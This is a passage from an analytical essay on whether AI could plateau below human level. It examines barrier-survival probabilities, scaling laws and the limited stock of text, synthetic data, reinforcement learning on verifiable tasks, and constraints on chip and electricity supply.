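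Bostrom offers such reasons in his discussion of whether humanity as a whole could reach a plateau. He argues that a difficulty consisting of a long series of feasible steps can only cause a delay. This is right if a finite number of steps leads to the goal. It doesn't apply to the AI that approaches a score of 90, which takes infinitely many feasible steps and never reaches the goal. Even a finite series can take extremely long. If the first of ten remaining steps takes a year and each later step takes twice as long as the one before, the series takes 1,023 years. Bostrom can ignore this because he is considering the very long term, but a thousand-year delay would be a plateau for everyone alive now.

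He thinks a difficulty could stop progress permanently only if people couldn't divide it into feasible steps. He imagines an enormously complex system that doesn't tolerate errors, which engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Current AI is almost the opposite. Developers train a neural network by correcting its mistakes a little at a time, and a model that is only half as good as they hoped is still useful. Complexity alone is therefore unlikely to stop AI progress, although the abilities AI still lacks could be different.

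Bostrom also considers whether humanity might simply decide to stop. Anyone who expects this has to answer four questions:

1. How would enough people become unwilling to continue, when innovation now seems almost impossible to stop?
2. How would the decision take effect worldwide, so that no country or underground movement carried on?
3. What would keep later generations from reversing it, over tens of thousands of years or more?
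4. Could whatever achieved all this, such as mind control or global surveillance, do so without transforming human life just as radically as the technology that people gave up?

These are serious challenges, but Bostrom is arguing against a broader claim than the one considered here. His plateau is a world in which no technology radically changes the human condition. A barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together, which he reasonably finds improbable. But AI could plateau while biotechnology transformed human life. Giving up one technology is also easier than giving up all of them, because people would keep the medicines, the energy and most of the wealth that other research brings.

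The question about mind control and surveillance is also a weaker objection to a plateau in AI alone. A government that watched every computer might keep AI below human level, even if life became very different from today. That would refute the claim that superhuman AI must come unless civilisation collapses. Harris could answer that permanent surveillance of everyone is itself a catastrophe, and many people would agree. A plateau without a catastrophe therefore requires a way to stop people from advancing AI that they could tolerate living under.

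A worldwide, lasting agreement on AI would be as hard to achieve as Bostrom supposes, and perhaps harder, because a single group that broke the rules could copy its model and run it anywhere.

### How long a barrier lasts

Suppose that a barrier to human-level AI, such as a law, has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. It survives *n* years with probability 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 36 per cent for 50 years, 13 per cent for 100 years and under 2 per cent for 200 years. It is more likely than not to fail within 35 years. Any barrier with a constant annual chance of failure, however small, will eventually fail.

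A barrier can last for ever only if it becomes more secure with time, and does so quickly enough. Suppose that the chance of failure is 2 per cent in the first year and then shrinks by 5 per cent a year, to 1.9 per cent, 1.805 per cent and so on. All these chances, over infinitely many years, add up to only 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The probability that the barrier never fails is

(1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.02 × 0.95)(1 − 0.02 × 0.95<sup>2</sup>)… ≈ *e*<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.67.

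A permanent plateau is possible even if the barrier is never perfectly secure, as long as the chance of breaking through it falls towards zero fast enough. Bostrom makes the same point about a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers, a cycle that will otherwise end with probability one. He thinks a plateau is also less likely to survive over longer periods, but that it has "a bit more staying power" than a cycle of collapses, since a very stable political system could preserve the status quo.

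An event that has probability one can still take an extremely long time to happen. Suppose a barrier has a 2 per cent chance of failing in the first year, half that chance in the second, a third of it in the third and so on. The chances add up to infinity, so the barrier is certain to fail eventually, yet it has a 75 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Proving that a plateau was bound to end would therefore not show that it would end within any period that people care about.

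The yearly chance of failure could also rise. A law against training powerful models becomes harder to enforce as the computing power needed gets cheaper. A restriction with a constant 2 per cent chance of failing each year has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but only about a 1 per cent chance if the yearly figure starts at 2 per cent and grows by 5 per cent a year. The yearly chance of failure could instead fall if governments became better at detecting secret projects, or if people grew used to a world without human-level AI and stopped wanting it. An estimate of how long a restriction would last depends more on which of these effects is stronger than on how well the restriction works in its first year.

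How long AI stays below human level also depends on how many things have to go wrong. Suppose ten countries agree not to build human-level AI, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year. If one departure is enough to ruin the agreement, it has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of lasting 50 years. The odds are much better if there are three barriers, such as a law, a shortage of chips and a lack of investment, and any one of them is enough to hold AI back. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of disappearing for good in any year, the chance that at least one lasts 50 years is 74 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because real barriers are rarely independent. Cheap chips, for instance, would ease a shortage, make investment more attractive and make a law easier to break.

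Harris's list is therefore incomplete, but that alone doesn't make a plateau likely. If power stations take ten years to build, a shortage of electricity can explain a ten-year pause, but not one that continues after they open. Anyone who predicts a plateau of decades has to explain why new supply, new methods or new investors would take that long to appear. For a permanent plateau, they also have to explain why the chance of a breakthrough or a broken agreement would keep falling, even though people can try again every year.

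## Running out of training data

Developers pretrain language models mostly on text written by people, which is in limited supply. Training sets have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the web grows much more slowly. If most of what AI can do comes from pretraining, as Pachocki believes, a shortage of text might keep AI below human level even if chips and money were unlimited.

### What a fixed supply of text does to a model

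Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known formula for this effect in 2022. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly weights) and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. The other letters on the right are constants estimated from the runs. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, since no one can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

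A developer with more chips can train a larger model, which shrinks the second term towards zero. But if there is no more text to train on, the third term stays fixed, and the loss cannot fall below *E* + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph, and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team had also rounded the constants too heavily. The original constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20.

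The correction changes the floor:

| Constants | Floor with 15 trillion tokens | Floor with 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original: *E* = 1.6934, *B* = 410.7, *b* = 0.2849 | 1.766 | 1.724 |
| Corrected: *E* = 1.8172, *B* = 2085.43, *b* = 0.3658 | 1.849 | 1.828 |

Fifteen trillion tokens is somewhat more than the largest training sets of 2024. With the corrected constants, twenty times that much text lowers the floor by only 0.021, which means the model typically gives the right next token about 2 per cent more probability. With the original constants, the reduction was about twice as large.

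The gains from extra text also shrink. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the data term falls by 28 per cent a year, so each year's improvement is 28 per cent smaller than the last. Improvements that shrink like this can continue for ever without reaching a given target.

But the formula is weak evidence about the largest models. Hoffmann's runs used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, so 300 trillion is 600 times the most the team tested. The standard error on *E* is 0.03, about as large as the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens. The fitting procedure also involves some guesswork. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual grid of starting values as entirely heuristic.

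The constants also describe one way of training on one body of text. Better algorithms or better text would change them and could lower the floor. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to do a nurse's or a manager's job, so we can't tell whether the floor would keep models below human level.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the standard estimate of the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* and later revised it with figures for 2024. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. This gave about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index.

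Much of this text is junk or duplicated. They judged that, once duplicates were removed, developers could train on 10 to 40 per cent of the remaining web text without much loss of performance. But training on the same text several times could be as useful as training once on up to five times as much text. After both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The paper's median date for using up the stock was therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would make progress stagnate.

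A larger stock of text would delay the date only a little. If there were ten times as much, growth at 2.4-fold a year would use it up only 2.6 years later. Private documents, the unindexed web or any other new source that multiplies the supply once would also bring only a short delay. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which together would cover less than two years of growth.

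By December 2026 the forecast period had begun, but the median date was still two years away. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compare the largest current models to container ships loaded with hundreds of trillions of tokens. That figure comes from an analogy, not a measurement, but if it is about right, developers have reached the predicted scale on time or early. They are still making progress. Villalobos and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They argued that public human text could not sustain the growth of training beyond this decade, but that synthetic data or more efficient learning might take over.

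### Repeating and filtering the text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text in several complete passes, called epochs. Villalobos and colleagues relied on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, who estimated that repetition could make a training set worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Each extra pass helps less than the one before, so reaching the top of that range would take a great many passes. Muennighoff's team also found that repeating text and adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75 per cent of the text.

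Filtering can help even when there is no new text. To test how much, Han and the podcaster Patel combined the best public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections from each of those years. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were largely independent, so together they would have cut it by a factor of about 44.

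This gain probably came from better text, not more text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the study's largest run, at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, would use about 6 billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Even the 2019 collection, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, held about 9 billion tokens.

It is doubtful how far the result applies to the leading models. A model that used the whole effective stock of human text without being overtrained would need about five billion times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run. They point out that a small model has little capacity, so it must be given only the best text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making enormous training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

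A developer who filters out most of the text has to repeat the rest dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Developers make the problem worse by training some models on up to 100 times as much text as Hoffmann's rule recommends, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

If filtering was the main source of progress, progress could stall when there is little left to filter out. Patel and Han raise this possibility but say they have no active reason to expect it. They think whether it happens depends on synthetic data, which their experiments didn't cover.

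### Synthetic data and model collapse

Synthetic data is training material that an AI produces. A model might rewrite a badly written web page as a clear explanation, or invent exercises for a textbook chapter. Its supply depends on computing power rather than on how much people write.

The main objection is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of human knowledge. Suppose one passage in every 100 mentions some rare disease. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 new passages, which become the only training text for the next model. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the next model nor any of its successors learns of it. If the cycle continues long enough, there is a 99 per cent chance that the disease disappears from the text, and a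 1 per cent chance that every passage mentions it.

The collapse in this example happens because the human text is discarded at each generation. If the original passages made up half of every training set, at least one passage in 200 would always mention the disease. Developers have strong reasons to keep the human text they already own. They have less control over new material from the web, which includes a growing amount of AI-written text.

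A model can't learn new facts about the world, such as the boiling point of a new compound, from its own writing, but it can work out the consequences of what it already knows. If a model finds a proof after a thousand failed attempts and a computer verifies it, the proof is a new and reliable piece of training text. Someone or something has to pick out the good output, though, or the next model will learn the mistakes as well.

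Patel and Han report that the AI companies use synthetic data widely. It is still unclear how much it helps, because the companies don't publish comparisons of large models trained with and without it. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to avoid training carelessly on model-generated data, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting plateau.

### Pretraining in 2026

OpenAI's loss record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, is the best public evidence on whether gains from pretraining are slowing. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the company's figures, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models gave the right next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. The losses are not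 comparable with the floors from Hoffmann's formula, because the test material is different and code is easier to predict than most prose.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70. By Cotra and Denain's calculation, the loss has fallen since February 2026 at about seven times the rate from 2022 through 2025. At the recent rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

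Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks the record confirms his view that pretraining never levelled off and had only become less fashionable than reinforcement learning. He would still like to see the losses plotted against training compute. That would be useful, because a graph of loss against time can't separate the effects of more compute, more text, better text and better algorithms.

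Another reason for caution is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the test set is small. The size of the acceleration also depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

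The acceleration might also be a single jump. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied the research it had accumulated all at once. If so, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

Results from Anthropic fit this explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Techkoll reports that METR found a less obvious acceleration in it. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Both companies could draw on the same public web, so a general shortage of text is unlikely to be why OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat.

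The 2026 figures therefore count against the claim that pretraining has already stalled, whichever explanation is right. They don't rule out a stall a few years later, and they provide little evidence about subjects in which good text is much scarcer than code.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their pretraining loss barely changed. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so most of the company's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. At the index's recent pace, 22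 points is about a year and a half of progress.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks produces its own data. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 99.9 per cent. A computer checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to the right ones. The developer needs only the problem, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power for the attempts, so nobody has to write out a solution.

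Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The capability indexes show no matching break for the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers: models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as written reasoning, and improvement at this can raise scores while the loss barely changes.

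If pretraining stopped improving, progress might therefore continue more slowly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose about half as fast as the best score among all the models compared, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, or to a world in which pretraining really had stopped improving, where the easiest gains from later training could soon run out.

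### Work that is hard to check

The strongest argument from data is that much human work has results that are slow, expensive or contentious to judge. Neither the web nor reinforcement learning gives a model many clear examples of doing such work well, so AI could level off at it however much text is available.

Training an AI to run a shop through repeated attempts could be very expensive. Andon Labs' shop lost $30,000. If training took a million scored attempts, as it easily might for short programming problems, and each attempt lost that much, the losses would total $30 billion. Luck also affects whether a shop survives, so small improvements are hard to detect. To detect reliably that a new strategy raises the survival rate from 50 to 52 per cent, an experimenter would need about 9,800 shops using it and another 9,800 using the old one.

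A single verdict also carries little information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit on average, when the model passes half the time. If the model passes once in a thousand attempts, the average is about a hundredth of a bit. Even a clear verdict doesn't show which of the manager's hundreds of decisions caused the failure.

In other work, such as writing a school policy or settling a dispute between colleagues, competent people disagree about what counts as success. More attempts don't solve that problem. A model can write 64 versions of a policy, and one may be excellent, but without an agreed test nobody can pick it out the way a computer can pick out a correct sum.

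The gap exists even within programming. METR examined AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents date from early 2026 or before, and METR notes that they might have done better with more guidance or human feedback. Still, a developer who rewards a model only for passing such tests doesn't reward everything an employer wants.

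### Whether training can cross the gap

One hope is that the skills a model learns in mathematics will transfer to all other work, since planning, noticing mistakes and trying another approach are useful in running a shop as well as in writing a proof. Results on messy work have improved, including the sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index. But AI companies also buy practice tasks that resemble real jobs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from transfer and how much from training on such tasks.

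Some evidence suggests that transfer is limited. WeirdML V2 was the one measure on which progress did not accelerate, and Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working within tight limits on tools and attempts, as the test requires. If training on ordinary programming tasks helps little with a slightly unusual kind of programming, it may help even less with management. But if progress on other work were also steady, as it has been on WeirdML, that would only delay human-level AI.

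Developers can also use another AI as the judge. It can mark a report against an expert's list of requirements in seconds, and recognising good work is often easier than producing it. But a judge's errors matter most when the model is weak. Suppose an AI judge accepts 95 per cent of good work and 10 per cent of bad work. If half of the model's attempts are good, about 90 per cent of the accepted work is good. If only one attempt in 20 is good, two-thirds of the accepted work is bad, and the model mostly learns to produce bad work that the judge accepts.

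A better judge would fix the example, and judges improve as models do, but only if someone can tell which judgements are right. That is the original problem again for work whose quality people dispute. A judge that counts requirements can also miss a fault that makes the work useless. At Epoch AI, models that met most of the requirements still produced no work that the staff would accept without changes.

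The remaining reply is that AI can learn on the job. If 20,000 shops used the same model for a year, their results would be enough to compare the strategies above, and every copy of the model could use the lessons. No human manager gets that much experience. OpenAI is already moving in this general direction. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois discusses the shift from verifiable rewards to messy real-world usefulness.

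It is hard to start training AI on the job, because few owners will let an AI that loses money manage their shop. Developers can get round this by giving AI part of the job first and having people correct it. Learning is also slow when results take a long time to arrive. If a skill takes ten rounds of improvement and each round needs two years of results, it will take 20 years to learn, however fast the computers are. This is the strongest argument that a data shortage could last for decades, but simulations or more informative feedback could shorten it.

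### Why a shortage of data is unlikely to be permanent

People learn all these jobs without trillions of words or millions of scored attempts, so human-level ability is possible with the amount of data a person gets. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 12 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping more than 90,000 years to finish. A new manager who has read a tiny fraction of that can learn the job from a few years of ambiguous results.

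Researchers could still take decades to find a method that learns as efficiently as people do. A newborn's brain has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people also learn by seeing, touching and acting. A count of the words a person hears and reads leaves all of this out. But a permanent plateau would require that researchers never find such a method, even though the human brain is a working example.

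Most of the ways round a data shortage use more computing power, because developers have to run a model to write synthetic text, make dozens of attempts at a problem or judge the results. Whether they can keep replacing human text this way depends on whether they can get enough chips and electricity.

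## Shortages of electricity and chips

TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips, and it buys its most important machines from a single supplier, ASML in the Netherlands. The finished chips then need data centres to house them and electricity to run them. A shortage at any of these stages could slow AI down, but it would have to last for decades to cause a plateau.

### From lithography machine to power station

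A factory makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine uses light and a patterned stencil to print one layer of the circuit, and the factory repeats this for about 70 layers. On the most advanced wafers, about 20 of the layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that produce it. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of tin until they give off the light, and nearly perfect mirrors direct it at the wafer.

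Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained in a March 2026 interview why ASML can't quickly make more EUV lithography machines. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million and depends on more than 10,000 suppliers, and few people can make its mirrors. ASML was making about 70 machines a year, and Patel expected it to reach only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030.

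He also worked out how much AI these machines can support. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with the newest chips from Nvidia, the leading designer, takes about 2 million EUV exposures, including those for memory. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so each gigawatt requires about three and a half machines for a year. Patel expects chip factories to have about 700 machines by 2030. If the factories used them only for AI chips, they could supply enough for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year, compared with 20 or 30 in 2026.

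The chips then go into servers in a data centre, which also needs cooling equipment and a connection to the electricity grid. If the local grid has no power to spare, someone has to build a power station. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long most of these steps take:

| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Delivery of new lithography machines | 12–18 months |
| Major upgrade of an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
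| New factory for the most advanced chips | 4–5 years, including permits |
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Connection to the grid | Varies by place; can be several years |
| Large power station | 2–3 years |

Some companies are much faster. Amazon has built data centres in eight months, according to Patel, and Elon Musk's company xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days. Companies can also work on several steps at once, so the total wait is closer to the time taken by the longest step than to the sum of all the steps, and no step takes nearly as long as a plateau would last.

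Lead times grow with the size of the project. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. On the trend in 2025, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

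These figures count arithmetic operations, so they leave out some of the improvement. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit agents more than arithmetic does.

Single sites are growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also reports that the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown faster mostly because chips do about 40 per cent more work each year for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site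 in Indiana first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Forecasts of the power one training run will draw in 2030 vary. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports that Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, jointly forecast more than 4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, suggests about 10 gigawatts. Much of the gap could come from different starting points. The power drawn by the largest runs has grown about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, starting from 100 megawatts in 2025 would give 4.1 gigawatts in 2030, while starting from 245 megawatts would give 10 gigawatts.

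Epoch acknowledges that developers may be unable to organise training runs of more than a few gigawatts by 2030. But developers don't have to put all the chips in one place. Google has already trained a model across several data centres, and Epoch has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

AI companies already want more chips than they can get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026. AI progress still sped up that year, so progress can be rapid during this kind of shortage as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

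### The case for a slowdown after 2028

The total compute available for training and running AI now grows about threefold a year. Benjamin Todd argues in his 80,000 Hours article, updated in October 2026, that it can't keep growing this fast much beyond 2028. Some of that growth came from chipmakers switching production from phones and computers to AI. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so switching the rest would only double the number of AI chips. After that, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which depends on how many machines ASML can deliver.

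Todd thinks world chip production might then grow by only 20 per cent a year from 2029. If chips also become 30 per cent more efficient each year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56. A hundredfold increase takes ln 100/ln 3 = 4.2 years at the present rate, and ln 100/ln 1.56 = 10.4 years at the slower one. If chips stopped improving as well, it would take 25 years:

| Increase in compute | At 3-fold a year | At 1.56-fold a year | At 1.2-fold a year |
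|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 10.4 years | 25.3 years |
| 10,000-fold | 8.4 years | 20.7 years | 50.5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12.6 years | 31.1 years | 75.8 years |

At Todd's slower rate, a chip shortage could cause a 30-year plateau only if human-level AI needed roughly a million times the compute developers had when the slowdown began.

The figure of 10.4 years is also slightly too pessimistic. Todd's 20 per cent is the growth in yearly production, and the total stock of chips keeps growing faster than production for some years after a slowdown. If compute has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If the next year's output is then 1.56 times the last year's, the stock still doubles that year. If output keeps growing at that rate, the stock grows a hundredfold in about nine years, provided the old chips stay in use.

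Todd estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five. A simple calculation gives almost the same range. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If algorithms kept improving at that pace after the slowdown, effective compute would grow about 4.7-fold a year, and what used to be two years of progress would take 2.8 years. If algorithmic progress slowed as much as compute growth, because researchers had less compute for experiments, the same progress would take 4.9 years.

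The slowdown might reach the leading companies later than others. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. If two companies had 20 per cent between them and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total. *AI in 2030* makes a similar point about single training runs, which used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity. Even a run that used all the capacity would have only 40 times that share.

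Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, also predicts a slowdown, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. It expects yearly growth to fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the world would have around 370 gigawatts of AI compute. The forecast is in gigawatts, so it leaves out gains in chip efficiency. If chips continue to do 40 per cent more work each year for the same electricity, computing power would still grow 1.75-fold a year in 2031, faster than in Todd's example.

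### Why electricity is the smaller problem

Chips would probably run short before electricity, though electricity has become a common worry about AI. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028, and they would need 40 per cent or more if AI grew another tenfold by 2030. On Todd's figures for US generating capacity (about 1,230 gigawatts, with almost 160 more by 2028), 40 per cent would be roughly 550 gigawatts. That is one and a half times what Europe 2031 expects AI to have worldwide in 2031. The joint forecast from EPRI and Epoch is also far lower, at a little more than 50 gigawatts for AI in the United States. If chip production grows as slowly as Todd fears, there won't be enough chips to use 550 gigawatts by 2030.

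AI companies can pay high prices for electricity because it is only a small part of their costs. In Patel's example, an hour's use of an older Nvidia chip costs $1.40, and doubling the price of electricity raises this to about $1.50. AI companies can therefore use generators that would be too expensive for most other customers.

Only three companies make the most efficient kind of gas power plant, and one buyer found that some turbine blades would not be available until after 2030. But Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generators, and data centres can also run on converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Patel expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to bypass the grid, partly because grid connections take so long.

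The grid also has spare capacity. Utilities build enough for the hottest days of the year, so about a fifth of it is idle most of the time. Patel suggests that batteries or small backup plants could cover the peaks and free around 200 gigawatts in the United States for data centres. He admits that regulations would make this difficult.

Workers may be harder to find than generators. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people during construction. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts in a year would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint", though he expects companies to reduce the need for it by assembling large sections of data centres in Asian factories. Higher wages would also attract more people into the trade. Recruiting them and overcoming local votes against data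 centres could both take years, but neither problem is a physical limit on the supply of electricity.

### Whether new supply ends the shortage

High prices should eventually increase the supply of chips as well, though more slowly. The three and a half EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost only 2.4 per cent more. Buyers could therefore pay for a large expansion of ASML and its suppliers.

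The suppliers have been slow to expand because they have lived through earlier booms and busts, and many don't believe the forecasts of demand for AI. Patel thinks they might catch up by 2035. Todd points out that TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, and could invest far more if AI generated trillions of dollars in revenue.

A second supplier of EUV machines would also help. Patel expects China to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. If Chinese firms took as long, they would start mass production in the second half of the 2030s. Export rules could still keep their machines or chips from some buyers.

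Companies can also use older factories, which make chips without EUV. Patel considers this possible if demand is high enough, but the loss in performance would be larger than a comparison of single chips suggests. A large model runs on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. If each chip has less computing power, more data has to move between chips.

A war over Taiwan would be a much more sudden shock. Todd thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories there and stop the supply of leading AI chips. He expects that an enormous effort to build factories in the United States, where TSMC already has some, would restore supply within a couple of years. This seems optimistic, since Epoch puts the lead time of a new factory at four to five years, and the new factories would also need EUV machines. But even ten years without new chips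 would only delay AI progress, and developers could keep training models on the chips they had.

AI would keep improving even if the industry stopped expanding. Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because constant spending would still add to the stock of chips, the chips would get better, and companies could train new models with the compute they already had.

The stock of chips can't grow forever on constant production, though, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If chips last five years and factories make the same number of equally good ones every year, the stock levels off at five years' production. In the earlier example, where the latest year's chips were two-thirds of the total, it would level off at 3.3 times its starting size. After that, more compute would require better chips or higher production.

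### What a lasting stop would require

A shortage could last for decades if human-level AI needed more compute than the whole economy could supply. In Todd's slowest scenario, the economy can't produce enough compute for AI to master long, messy work any time soon, and much of the world looks fairly normal for decades.

We can roughly estimate how much compute human-level AI would have to need for shortages of electricity and chips to keep it out of reach. At the end of 2025, AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity. The world uses about 23,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 2,600 gigawatts. If AI eventually used half that much, it would have 44 times as much power as in 2025. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis in which chips can improve at least 50-fold before they reach physical limits. If chips improved 50-fold and all of the gain went into doing more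 work with the same electricity, AI would have about 2,200 times as much compute as in 2025.

If human-level AI needed a million times the compute of 2025, the power supply would have to grow by a further factor of about 460. World electricity demand has been growing by 2.7 per cent a year, and at that rate the increase would take 230 years. In that case, AI would reach a true plateau below human level without a catastrophe or a ban.

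But several unlikely things would all have to be true. Chips could improve at least fifty-fold, and the real limit may be much higher. The electricity supply could grow far faster than 2.7 per cent a year if AI companies were willing to pay for it. The requirement would also have to stay at a million, even though a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently need a lot of power.

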